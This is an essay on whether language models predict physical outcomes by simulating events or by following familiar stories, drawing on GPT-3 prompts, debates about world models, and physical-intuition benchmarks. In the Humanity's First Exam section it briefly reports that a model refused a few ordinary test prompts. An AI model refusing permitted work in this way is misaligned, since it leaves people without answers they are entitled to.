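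Marcus and Davis anticipated that defenders would point to this result, and objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. That is a strong reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about drinks, but weaker evidence that GPT-3 had no information about grape juice, since a model can have information that it uses only after some prompts.

The defence is also incomplete, because poison tales rarely involve grape juice. A model that predicted text well would therefore treat the juice as evidence that the passage was not a cautionary tale. If the passage in the invented example were only 7 times as probable in a cautionary tale as in a plain report, instead of 70 times, the weight of the cautionary tale would fall to 0.19 and the probability of harm to about 0.16. So even as a prediction of text, "You are now dead" suggests that GPT-3 gave too little weight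 to the grape juice.

### Re-runs on newer models

In *My Bet*, Alexander also tried six of the failed prompts from the Technology Review article on a 2022 version of GPT-3 and gave it a score of four and a half out of six. In the grape juice scene, the drinker now took a sip to see whether grape juice ruins the taste of cranberry juice. In another scene, a dining table has to go through a doorway narrower than the table. The old model's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw, while the new model's was to remove the table's legs.

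Davis and Marcus responded by rerunning the whole set without the repeats, which left 80 prompts. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, a difference that could easily arise by chance with so few prompts. But they found that the newer model strayed from the subject less and gave fewer bizarre answers.

They also objected that Alexander tested only prompts the old model had failed, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. The newer model did make some new mistakes. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five. Random variation makes this problem worse. If a model gets each prompt right half the time, it will get about three of six failed prompts right on a retest, even if the model hasn't changed.

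In June 2022, the newer model's predictions for the four drinks varied with what was in the glass. It predicted that the drinker would taste the bleach, spit it out and pour the rest down the drain. The lubricant would make the juice sickly sweet, and the drinker would spit that out too. The suntan lotion would have no effect. The grape juice, which the 2020 model had treated as a poison, would not taste great but would probably be fine. Davis and Marcus scored these answers as two successes, a failure and a flawed answer, which is worse than the three successes the 2020 model got from its most probable continuations. Grading each answer separately misses the variation between drinks, because the 2020 model could get three out of four by predicting harm every time.

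Part of the change may have come from a shift in how likely the model was to produce different kinds of text. OpenAI had trained the 2022 version to follow instructions, which would make it more likely to give plain information than to tell a story. For instance, after the drinker pours the bleach away, the answer turns into a paragraph on the symptoms of swallowing bleach, like a page of medical advice. The model could have improved in this way without learning anything more about bleach or juice.

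In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), Marcus accepts that individual answers had improved but argues that the general problem, a lack of models of the world, remained. He adds that, since the training data were secret, OpenAI might even have included the published examples. He offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. By then they disagreed mainly about what the failures meant.

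Writing new prompts can show whether a fix is specific to the published ones. Alexander took an older set of prompts that had defeated GPT-2, tried a similar example alongside each, and concluded that OpenAI had not put in the originals by hand. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) wrote new prompts that still produced strange answers, though he says his selection somewhat favored failures. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and the model answered that it would take at least nine months because a new cow takes that long to be born.

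Two of Davis's cow prompts test whether rewording a question changes the model's answer. When he asked *when* Bess, who died yesterday, would be alive again, the model described her bones on display in a museum, where she would be alive "in the sense that people will be able to see her". When he asked whether Bess would *ever* be alive again, it said she never would. The facts are the same in both prompts, but most questions that begin with "when" have an answer that mentions a time.

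In a third prompt, Bess has given 7 gallons of milk a day for five years but died yesterday. Asked how much she would produce next week, the model answered that "logically" she would produce none because she was dead, but "mathematically" she would produce 49 gallons. The model could evidently use the fact of her death, but it also followed the usual pattern of an arithmetic exercise.

GPT-4 came out the next year, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that it correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post, including the grape juice scene. The tester had first asked it for short answers, which would also make a story less likely.

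Commenters disagreed about what this meant. One strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the published prompts. Another replied that the web pages containing those prompts also contained GPT-3's bad continuations, so a model that copied them would write "You are now dead". This is a good argument against verbatim copying, but GPT-4 could still have learned from the criticism, since the Technology Review article explains right below the prompt that people drink cranberry and grape juice together. A third commenter had reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That is better evidence of a general improvement, though it comes from very few cases.

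GPT-4 is more than three years old, and people have been discussing the cranberry prompts online since 2020, so a correct answer to them from a current model would be almost no evidence of how it makes predictions.

### What each kind of predictor would say about a mug

The table below applies the three ways of predicting to the mug on the kitchen table, with "ceramic things break when they fall" as the rule of thumb. Every row's prompt is a question about what would physically happen, so a wrong answer is still wrong even if it would be a good continuation of a story.

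In the last row, gravity is a hundredth of its normal strength. The mug takes almost four seconds to reach the floor and lands at about 0.38 metres per second, the speed it would reach by falling less than a centimetre under normal gravity. A simulation gets this right only if it uses the weaker gravity. A model that follows the usual story might still predict that the mug breaks, or it might associate weak gravity with stories about space and predict that the mug floats.

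A model might have a separate stereotype for steel mugs, which tend to clatter in stories, and so get the second row right without representing the fall. It would need many such stereotypes to get every row right, and more if the researcher kept changing the objects.

| Case | Simulation | Rule of thumb | Stereotyped narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: ceramic mug, tile floor | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
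| Unusual: steel mug, tile floor | Survives, perhaps with a dent | Survives | Breaks |
| Unusual: ceramic mug, thick rug | Probably survives | Breaks | Breaks |
| Reworded: ceramic mug, tile floor, in the style of a bedtime story | Breaks | Breaks | Survives, or someone mends it |
| Changed law: ceramic mug, tile floor, a hundredth of normal gravity | Sinks slowly and survives | Breaks | Breaks, or floats away |

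## Whether predicting text requires predicting the world

GPT-3's ending to the grape juice scene was wrong about what juice does, and it may also have been a poor prediction of the next line. Some researchers expect both kinds of error to shrink together, because they think a model can predict text very well only by learning how the events in the text come about.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. To predict the next token well, he said, is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that this is statistics, but argued that a network can compress the statistics only by learning what it is about the world that produces them. Patel had asked whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance, so Sutskever's example was people, whose thoughts and feelings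 he believed a network could deduce from text. Applied to physical events, the argument goes like this:

1. Much text reports events that physics governs.
2. So the next words depend partly on how events turn out.
3. A good enough predictor must capture that dependence.
4. Trained models are good enough in the cases at issue.

If all of this is true, trained models capture how physical events turn out, at least in those cases.

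Suppose a student's lab notes describe a plank on a pivot, with 2 kilograms placed 30 centimetres to the left and 3 kilograms placed 25 centimetres to the right. The notes continue, "When I let go, the plank tipped to the". The next word is "right", because 3 × 25 is more than 2 × 30. A network that doesn't use the numbers can at best give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69. A network that compares the products could give "right" a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01, so training rewards making the comparison.

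### What people leave out

Most dropped objects are never mentioned in any text. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. In 2006, motorcycles in the United States crashed about 1,200 times as often as planes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

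Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more. People don't normally write "I paid for the book and then I owned it". They may also hardly ever state some physical facts, such as that solid objects keep their shape or that you can't grab something out of reach.

Reporting bias affects even a perfect predictor of text, since the loss rewards matching the proportions in the text. For a given scene,

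odds of breaking in text = odds of breaking in life × (chance that someone reports a break ÷ chance that someone reports a survival)

Suppose that 30% of glasses dropped on a wooden floor break, and that people are 20 times as likely to write about a glass that broke as about one that didn't. The odds of breaking are then 3 to 7 in life and 60 to 7 in text, so the glass breaks in about 90% of written accounts. If 5% of glasses dropped on a thick rug break, the same reporting bias raises the share to about 51% in written accounts. Glasses break more often in text than in life on both surfaces, but they still break more often on wood than on the rug. A model could learn that difference and still predict too many broken glasses.

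People also convey obvious facts without stating them. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A predictor that learns when writers use "but" has learned something about which outcomes people expect.

The best evidence that models can correct for the bias concerns colour. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) asked people for the typical colours of objects, because counts from text would have the same bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues used these answers to test models of different sizes in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google Books, and the small model RoBERTa ranked green as the usual colour of bananas. For 198 objects with a single typical colour, choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name gave the right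 answer 44% of the time, and small models did no better. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were right 82% and 81% of the time when given five examples in the prompt.

Larger models had evidently learned more than which words occur side by side. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have picked up the colours from longer passages, or learned that "most bananas" calls for a different colour from "a banana". In either case, the models would still have learned from text. But a model can store a banana's colour as a fixed fact, while the outcome of a fall depends on the details of the scene.

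*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that reporting bias makes it difficult for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It adds that people who depend on language have a similar problem, since blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the fact that sighted people say little about those colours.

More data of the same kind may not help, because the people who write it tend to leave out the same things. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, observe that someone captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will fall. They estimate that only 0.2% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions, express what comes before or after an event. Making models larger and adding more captions did not by default produce the missing skills, but asking people to write the omitted information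 did. The models tested take images as input, and some were fairly old. Captions also leave out more than accident reports or repair manuals do, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained on all kinds of text.

Fiction complicates this further because the author decides what happens. A cartoon character who runs off a cliff hangs in the air until he looks down. But most authors let mugs fall as they normally would, and a model can learn to predict different physics in a cartoon than in an engineer's report. Much text still reports physical events, though writers choose which events to report and sometimes invent them.

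### Words that give the outcome away

A language model can predict the description of a physical outcome without working out the physics if earlier text has already revealed the outcome. A newspaper article headed "Three hurt as scaffold collapses" may go on to describe the overloaded planks and the missing brace, but the headline has already given the result. Similarly, "unfortunately" before "the vase" suggests that the vase will break. A model needs to work out physical outcomes only where earlier words have not revealed them, so counting all the falling objects in the training text would exaggerate how much physics a model can learn from it.

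### Shortcuts and rare scenes

A predictor can use a shortcut to get most of the reduction in loss that knowing the physics would give. In the example of the plank, suppose the heavier side goes down in 95 of every 100 written accounts, because people usually put the weights at similar distances. A network that uses only the weights and gives the heavier side a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20. That is 71% of the way from the loss of a coin toss to the zero loss of a perfect prediction. If the heavier side went down in every account, comparing the weights would predict as well as comparing the products of weight and distance, so the network could minimize its loss without learning about distance. The network that predicted orbits without using Newton's law is a real case of good predictions from something other than the expected state.

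The natural reply, suggested by Sutskever's remark about compression, is that no shortcut works everywhere. A model trained on trillions of tokens encounters planks, ladders, cranes and overloaded shelves, and one general rule may take up less of the network than a separate shortcut for each. But the strength of this argument depends on how much the general rule reduces the loss, and for rare scenes the reduction is tiny.

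Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.05 in a scene like the one with the mug on a string, where someone working out the physics would be almost certain. The error costs about 3 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. If such tokens make up one in a million, the effect on the average loss is

3 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000003 nats

Fixing the error would lower an average loss of 2 nats per token to 1.999997. Two models could therefore have practically the same loss and make opposite predictions about the mug. A low average loss is poor evidence that a model predicts unusual scenes well, and those are the cases that could distinguish simulation from narrative.

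Training can still teach rare scenes. A trillion tokens would contain a million of these, and each one pushes the weights towards a better prediction. If a single rule also corrected a thousand other kinds of scene, each as rare and as badly predicted, the saving would rise to about 0.003 nats. The incentive to learn one odd scene on its own is weak, and how well a model predicts it depends on what the model has learned from other scenes.

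In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). This is compatible with his earlier claim, which was about predicting the next token *well enough*, but it makes it harder to assume that existing models meet that condition in unfamiliar scenes.

### Sutton's objection

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel suggested that a system would have to build a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of text. Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, disagreed. He said a world model would let you predict what will happen, whereas language models can only "predict what a person would say". He argued that people have models of the world, but that imitating people is different from building such a model.

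Sutton added that language models don't predict how a user will respond to them either. Patel replied that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer the question well, but denied that it had a prediction "in the substantive sense", because it would not be surprised by what the user then said and would not change as a result. Patel suggested that models do this in next-token training, when they predict what comes next and update on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, which is an action rather than the world's response to that action.

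Sutton's objection combines a claim about what a model can predict with a claim about whether it keeps learning. The second claim matters less for the mug, because a video game's physics engine never learns from a surprise and still predicts by applying a transition rule to a state. Sutton says language models lack a "transition model of the world", a belief about what will happen if you do something, which an agent learns by acting and seeing the consequences. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel objects to making that learning process part of the definition. He says that refusing to call a model's representations a world model defines the term by "the process we think is necessary to build one" instead of by what a world model can do.

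Predicting text is largely the same as predicting events when the writer is recording what happened. In the lab notes, the student wrote "right" because the plank tipped to the right. The two tasks differ when writers are mistaken or are telling a story. For example, people have long repeated that a penny dropped from a skyscraper could kill someone on the pavement, although air resistance keeps it too slow to do so. A model that accurately predicts what people say would therefore predict a death in many casual conversations. Other texts correct the myth, so a model can learn both answers, and the prompt may determine which one it gives.

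A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought Patel and Sutton had talked past each other because Patel had science and engineering in mind while Sutton was thinking of infants. This difference affects what each would accept as a prediction, since an engineer can often work out how a beam will behave from a drawing and known laws, whereas an infant learns what a cup does by pushing it off a tray.

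### Training on checkable outcomes

Once a reasoning model has been trained to predict text, its developers reward it for correct results, which seems to supply some of what Sutton says is missing. A program, for example, passes or fails its tests regardless of what a person would have said about it. Patel similarly argued that a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems.

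Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. His distinction holds for some parts of the mug problem. Training on physics exercises can reward a model for calculating that a mug reaches the floor at 3.8 metres per second, because that number is in the answer key. But the model can't learn from this training whether that speed cracks this kind of ceramic unless somebody has dropped mugs and recorded the results.

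But predicting an event from a written description is often closer to mathematics than to an infant's experiments. The description gives the height of the table and the length of the string, and the model has to apply familiar facts to them. If the model has already learned those facts from text, training on checkable problems could improve its ability to apply them, which Sutton accepts as computation. Some researchers go further and reward models for predicting the next state of a simulated environment.

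Sutton would still object to the simulated environment. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls synthetic data a mistake because any program that generates it is a "small world" that leaves out details such as the wear in a robot's motors. The interviewer mentions self-driving cars, which some companies train largely in simulation. Javed, Sutton's former student, replies that engineers had to keep checking those simulations against real driving and fixing the errors. He thinks agents should learn from simulators too, but from ones they build and correct themselves.

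A small simulated world may be enough for household scenes, because the motion of a mug on a string doesn't depend on how worn any part is. A network that learned an approximate transition rule from an imperfect simulator would still be simulating when it used the rule. Training on outcomes therefore answers much of Sutton's objection about what models can predict, but not his complaint that a model's weights never change in use. A user can tell the model that the mug bounced, and its next prediction can take that into account, but the information is lost when the conversation ends.

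### What "Simulators" claims

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay by the pseudonymous Janus, is easy to mistake for a claim that language models run physics internally. Janus calls a model like GPT-3 a simulator and the things that appear in its text, such as characters and conversations, simulacra. The simulation takes place in the text. The state is everything written so far, and the transition rule is to draw a token from the model's probabilities and add it to the end:

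*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ followed by a token drawn from *p*(· | *x*ₜ)

The model is thus analogous to the laws of physics, and the characters to things that obey them. Janus points out that when a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics are deficient. Likewise, a character's false answer doesn't necessarily mean that the network lacks the information.

This doesn't imply that a network represents the height of a table. A rule that always continued a story about a mug by describing broken pieces would also evolve text from one state to the next. Janus notes that text leaves out much of what produced it, and asks what happens if several sets of "laws" fit the training text equally well but disagree about unfamiliar cases. The shortcut for the plank raises the same problem.

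A critical reviewer of the essay objected that a simulator, in the ordinary sense, predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, and that language models probably don't work this way inside. The reviewer gave the example of a web page that prints a hash followed by the original text. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse. The person who made the page started with the text, but a model predicting the page gets the hash first and has to predict the text from it. Imitating the person's steps would not help the model do this, so predicting a document can be a different task from simulating how someone produced it.

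Defenders answered that the essay describes the sequence of tokens and makes almost no claim about how each one is computed. The reviewer replied that almost any system that feeds its output back into itself would then count as a simulator, which makes the label uninformative. One defender gave an example in which the label is informative. After the opening moves of a game played by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, a system trained to win will play its own best move, while a system trained to predict games will try to continue as Carlsen would.

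That is a useful prediction about base models, though further training can make an assistant's output less like a continuation of its prompt. It also fits Sutton's description of language models fairly well, since continuing like Carlsen means predicting what a person would do. If the essay is right, we should expect the model to continue the mug prompt in a way that suits that kind of text, which it could do by working out the fall or by following the usual story.

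## What scores on physical-intuition tests show

In most tests of physical intuition, a model chooses between two options or judges whether an event could happen, and researchers report the share of right answers. A high share is stronger evidence of simulation when the model had fewer other ways to find the answers. Test designers have tried to rule out these other ways one at a time.

### Choosing a method that works

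*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) asked models which of two methods would achieve a household goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. In the first method, you squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go. In the second, you press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. Both descriptions mention suction, so that word doesn't identify the right method. You can work out the answer by thinking about the air. Squeezing pushes air out, and when you let go, the bottle springs back and draws the yolk in.

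When people invent such goals unprompted, they mostly think of ordinary uses for forks and hammers. To get less typical goals, Bisk and colleagues showed their writers pages from Instructables, a website of instructions for making things. Each writer described a goal, a method that works, and a similar method that doesn't. In about 60% of the pairs, the methods differ by only one or two words.

Options can give the answer away by themselves. If the writers had tended to make the wrong methods longer, a model could have scored well without reading the goal. Bisk and colleagues checked that right and wrong methods had similar lengths and vocabularies. They also trained a small language model called BERT on 5,000 items, then discarded any other item that simple classifiers could answer from BERT's representations. This removes the clues BERT could pick up, but a stronger model might find others.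 Some wrong options are also silly enough to reject without simulating anything. One item about piercing ears offers a choice between visiting a professional and using a needle half an inch thick.

PIQA tests physical common sense by asking which of two methods would achieve an everyday goal. In 2019, the best model, RoBERTa, chose correctly 77% of the time after training on about 16,000 similar items, while people scored 95%. Random guessing scores 50% on average, so a model that answered 54% of the items correctly and chose at random on the rest would also score about 77%.

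RoBERTa was right 90% of the time when the methods differed in the word "spoon", but it did little better than chance when they differed in "before" and "after", or "top" and "bottom". For example, to remove a strawberry's stem with a straw, you push the straw up from the bottom, but RoBERTa chose the top. Swapping such words keeps the same objects but changes their order or arrangement, so a predictor that relied on which things usually go together would have trouble with these items.

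### Leaks and familiar scenes

A test item leaks when it appears with its answer in a model's training text. A model that had memorised half of a two-option test and guessed the rest would score about 75%, close to RoBERTa's result. PIQA has been public since 2019, so a high score from a current model could come partly from memory.

Removing copies of the test from the training text wouldn't fully solve this. The water-bottle method is a well-known kitchen trick, and a model that has read about it can answer the item without having seen PIQA. Bisk and colleagues had to search the web to confirm that some of the models' apparent mistakes were correct. For this reason, they thought models trained on enough web text might eventually beat people. They also warned that someone could match human scores by training heavily on similar material, which they said was "very much not the point".

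New or secret items prevent a model from memorising the test, but they can't show whether it simulates events or follows a stereotyped narrative if the usual outcome is always the right one.

### Cancelling out word frequency

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built each item from two contexts and two outcomes. For example, the contexts might be "Maria dropped the vase" (*C*₁) and "Maria lifted the vase" (*C*₂). The outcomes are then "The vase is moving toward the ground" (*T*₁) and "The vase is moving away from the ground" (*T*₂). A model gets half a point for each of these that holds:

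*p*(*T*₁ | *C*₁) > *p*(*T*₁ | *C*₂)

*p*(*T*₂ | *C*₂) > *p*(*T*₂ | *C*₁)

Each line compares the same outcome after two different contexts, so a model that ignores the context can't score above chance. This is true even if "toward the ground" is ten times as common in text as "away from the ground".

A language model could still get answers right by associating "dropped" with "toward the ground". To test how well association does alone, the researchers tried a simple program that adds up a vector for each word and picks the context closest to the outcome. It scored 39%, worse than guessing, probably because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish a ball bigger than a box from a box bigger than a ball. But the language models tended to do better on the parts of the test where this program did better, and people didn't. Association evidently helped the models, though it couldn't have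 produced their whole score.

The best of 20 open-weight models scored 80% overall, and people scored 95%. The table shows scores for the parts of the test that deal with objects, materials and space. The third column shows the highest of the 20 models' scores in each row, which makes the models look slightly better than they are.

| Part of EWoK | What an item might contrast | Best model | Average model | People |
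|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material dynamics | Fabric folds, liquid pours | 88.5% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| Physical dynamics | A ball that rolls or slides | 92.0% | 70.6% | 83.3% |
| Physical interactions | Dropping and lifting | 75.9% | 67.2% | 91.0% |
| Material properties | Transparent and opaque | 75.5% | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Physical relations | Bigger and smaller | 72.3% | 62.7% | 88.6% |
| Spatial relations | Left and right | 74.9% | 61.5% | 95.8% |

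A model can answer the vase item with a rule of thumb, or just from the meaning of the word "drop". Some of the spatial items come closer to testing simulation. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns left, so the piano is now on Ali's right. To work this out from the scene, a model has to represent where the piano is and update its position relative to Ali after the turn. The average model did worst on spatial relations, where the gap between models and people was also largest. This is some evidence that 2024 models were better at connecting words than at updating a scene.

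Ivanova and colleagues also made five versions of the test with different names, objects and places, which should not affect the answers. One small model, phi-2, scored between 70% and 77% depending on the version, while people scored between 94% and 96%.

The score also depends on how researchers ask the question. MPT-7B got 73% when they compared its probabilities. When they asked it to rate each pairing from 1 to 5, it rated the right pairings higher only 2% of the time, because it kept giving the same number.

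The newest models in the study are from 2024, so these scores are out of date. The researchers put the test items behind an access agreement, and the templates in password-protected files, to keep both out of later training data.

### Failures of seeing and failures of prediction

Video tests remove the written description, and so most of the word associations. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made short clips with a video-game engine and asked whether the events in them were possible. In one set of four clips, a ball rolls down a path, which a brick blocks in two of the clips. In the possible clips, the ball bounces off the brick, or rolls straight on if there is no brick. In the impossible clips, it rolls straight through the brick, or bounces where there is no brick. Each motion is therefore possible once and impossible once, so a model that uses only the ball's motion,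 or only the presence of the brick, gets half of the clips right.

People judged 96% of the clips in the main set correctly, by majority vote among three viewers. The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 56%, and GPT-4o got 54%, even though the researchers reported each model's best result over many runs. This seems to show that the models of 2025 had almost no grasp of solid objects.

A low score might also show that the models couldn't follow the video. A model that missed the brick could apply the right rule and still give the wrong answer. Gemini's software took in one frame per second, so Bordes and colleagues stretched the clips to give it more frames. Most of the models did worse with more frames. The researchers also chose scenes in which something hides an object for a while or the camera looks away, so a model has to remember what it saw.

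Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, cite IntPhys 2 alongside GRASP, an earlier benchmark that tests whether a model can connect words to a simulated video and whether it understands the physics. They conclude that strong reasoning in language generally doesn't carry over to robust physical prediction and control. That is a fair summary of the scores, but many of the tests behind it require models to interpret images or control something, so the scores alone don't show that the models fail at prediction.

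Models trained on video also struggle with these clips. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, scored 98% on the original IntPhys test but about 54% on IntPhys 2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on several newer video models, and the probes distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 roughly 55% to 68% of the time. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), probes of V-JEPA 2 scored about 58% on the same distinction but about 98% on the appearance of the clips, though the two tasks aren't on a common scale, according to the paper. The low scores on IntPhys 2 can't be due only to a habit of following stories, since models that learn from video also score low.

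*PhyGround* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of failure by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated the physics of computer-generated videos from 1 to 5. In one video, a thrown frisbee falls so unrealistically that people gave its gravity a 1, but Gemini gave it a 5. In another, two steel balls collide and come to rest. People rated the collision 4.7, but Gemini gave it a 1 and said that it violated conservation of momentum. If the balls were equally heavy and met head-on at the same speed, their total momentum was already zero, so stopping wouldn't violate that law. Gemini could name the law but may have misjudged the motion, misapplied the law, or both.

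The simplest way to distinguish errors in perception from errors in prediction is to ask a model the same question about a video clip and about a written description of the same scene. If the model fails on the clip but answers correctly from the description, the problem is perception. If it fails on both, the problem is more likely to be prediction.

### Getting every version right

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large test of easy questions. It has 544 prompts, many with pictures. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, in which the wording, names or layout change but the task stays the same. The researchers ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models and estimated how often a model would get all four prompts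 in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% on the family score, which requires correct answers on four runs of each of a family's four prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 98% on single tries and 92% on families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 on families, partly because it refused to answer a few prompts. The family score is so strict that a model with 23 of 24 answers right in a family scores only a third for it, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the failed prompt's six runs leave out the wrong answer.

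Comparing the two scores also shows whether a model's errors are scattered or concentrated in a few prompts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because nearly all of its errors came from about 11 prompts that it got wrong almost every time. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes a similar distinction between models that plainly can't do a task and models whose performance looks adequate but is unstable.

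Consistency across versions of a scene is better evidence than accuracy of whether a model uses the scene's state. Suppose each family in a test has four versions of a scene, such as a falling mug, and the usual story gives the right outcome in three of them. A model that always follows the usual story gets 75% of single answers right but no family completely right. A model that simulates, but makes random errors 5% of the time, gets 95% of single answers and 81% of families right. The two models differ by 20 points in accuracy and 81 points in consistency.

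This works only if the versions include one where the usual story gives the wrong answer. Most of the changes in Humanity's First Exam are superficial, so a high family score mainly shows that irrelevant details don't affect the model's answers. A model could also pass by using a rule of thumb that happens to fit all four versions. In an older comparison, *ABench-Physics* (2025), models from 2024 and 2025 scored 19 to 28 points lower on varied versions of physics problems than on fixed ones. OpenAI's o3, for instance, dropped from 79% to 51%.

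Humanity's First Exam also gives little evidence about physical prediction in particular. Only 16 of its prompts, in four families, test physical common sense, so failing one family lowers a model's score on that part by 25 points. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. Models can be compared with people only on single tries, because nobody tested people on repeats and variants. Individual people got 91% on the first prompt of each family, and most of their errors were slips.

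Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, especially misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and only 8% to answering the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. The nine best models got 83% to 97% of families right when the prompts were text only, and 64% to 89% when they included images. More written reasoning raised the average family score by about 14 points on physical common sense but by only 2 on counting objects. Reasoning can't easily make up for an object the model didn't notice. Text-only scenes are therefore the fairer test of whether current models predict events by simulation or by stereotyped narrative.

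### Why research calculations are a different skill

Current models do very well at formal physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, run as an agent able to search the web and write programs, got 49 right, and 46 without web access. The researchers initially marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found errors in the physicists' own solutions. Expert re-grading in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found broken evaluations and showed that leading physics benchmarks are close to saturation.

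In one of the 50 problems, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the agent has to find the width of the main disturbances that form just above the plate. The expected solution is to set up a three-dimensional grid, solve the equations of fluid flow numerically, and measure the result. This is simulation, but it happens in a program that the agent writes. The network has to choose the equations and set them up correctly, which it could do without being able to simulate a fluid, or a falling mug, in its own activations.

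The problems also arrive in a form that does some of the work. The prompt about the plate states the speed, the length and the height that matter. Someone who mentions that a mug is tied to a hook with two metres of string doesn't say that the length of the string should be compared with the height of the table, and a model has to notice this for itself. (Chandra and colleagues did add some irrelevant values to their problems, so the agents had to do a little of this selection.)

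Memory helps too. Most agents did about as well without the web as with it, although many problems rely on detailed formulas from earlier papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. Some errors look like a research-level version of following the usual story. On a four-dimensional problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a related paper that hold only in five dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 once took its starting data from a paper it had found instead of from the prompt, a mistake it didn't make without web access.

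Stereotyped narrative can't explain Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50. The answers are numbers that nobody could guess, and as far as the researchers know, none were public at the time, so Astra must have used the details of each problem. The result shows that a model can derive consequences from a precise description, but not whether the same model does so when someone asks in passing what will happen to a mug.

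Scores are lower when a model has to find out about a scene for itself. *PhysMent* (2026) tested seven frontier models on 105 scenes in a physics simulator, where they had to run experiments to get information. None got more than 67% right overall, and allowing more rounds of experiments didn't reliably help. A model can fail this test by choosing poor experiments or losing track of a long exchange, so the low scores don't show that it would mispredict a fully described scene.

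## Everyday scenes in which a small change alters the outcome

Turning on a stove warms a pot of soup on it, but not one on the table. A model that follows the usual story about soup and stoves would predict that the soup gets warmer in both scenes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested people and language models on hundreds of short scenes in which a small change like this should alter the answer.

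Their 433 prompts fall into 11 categories. In five of these, something happens to an object, such as someone bumping a table. In the other six, a person turns or walks, and the reader has to work out whether something is now "behind" or "North of" that person. Each scene comes in two framings. One leaves out the outcome: the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". The other leaves out part of the cause: Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, and the reader chooses whether it was on the table or the stove. (EWoK also recombines contexts and outcomes in this way.)

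In January 2025, the researchers gave each of 142 people 55 prompts. They ran the whole set on 46 models, 42 of them open-weight. Guessing scores 50% on average. People scored 71%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the open-weight model whose answers best matched people's, scored 61%.

The table shows four pairs of scenes, with the answer that Studdiford and Lupyan count as correct for each scene. The scenes come from lists of the easiest and hardest items in each category, so they are more extreme than most items. Gemma 3 27B, an older open-weight model, predicted the dramatic outcome in all eight scenes.

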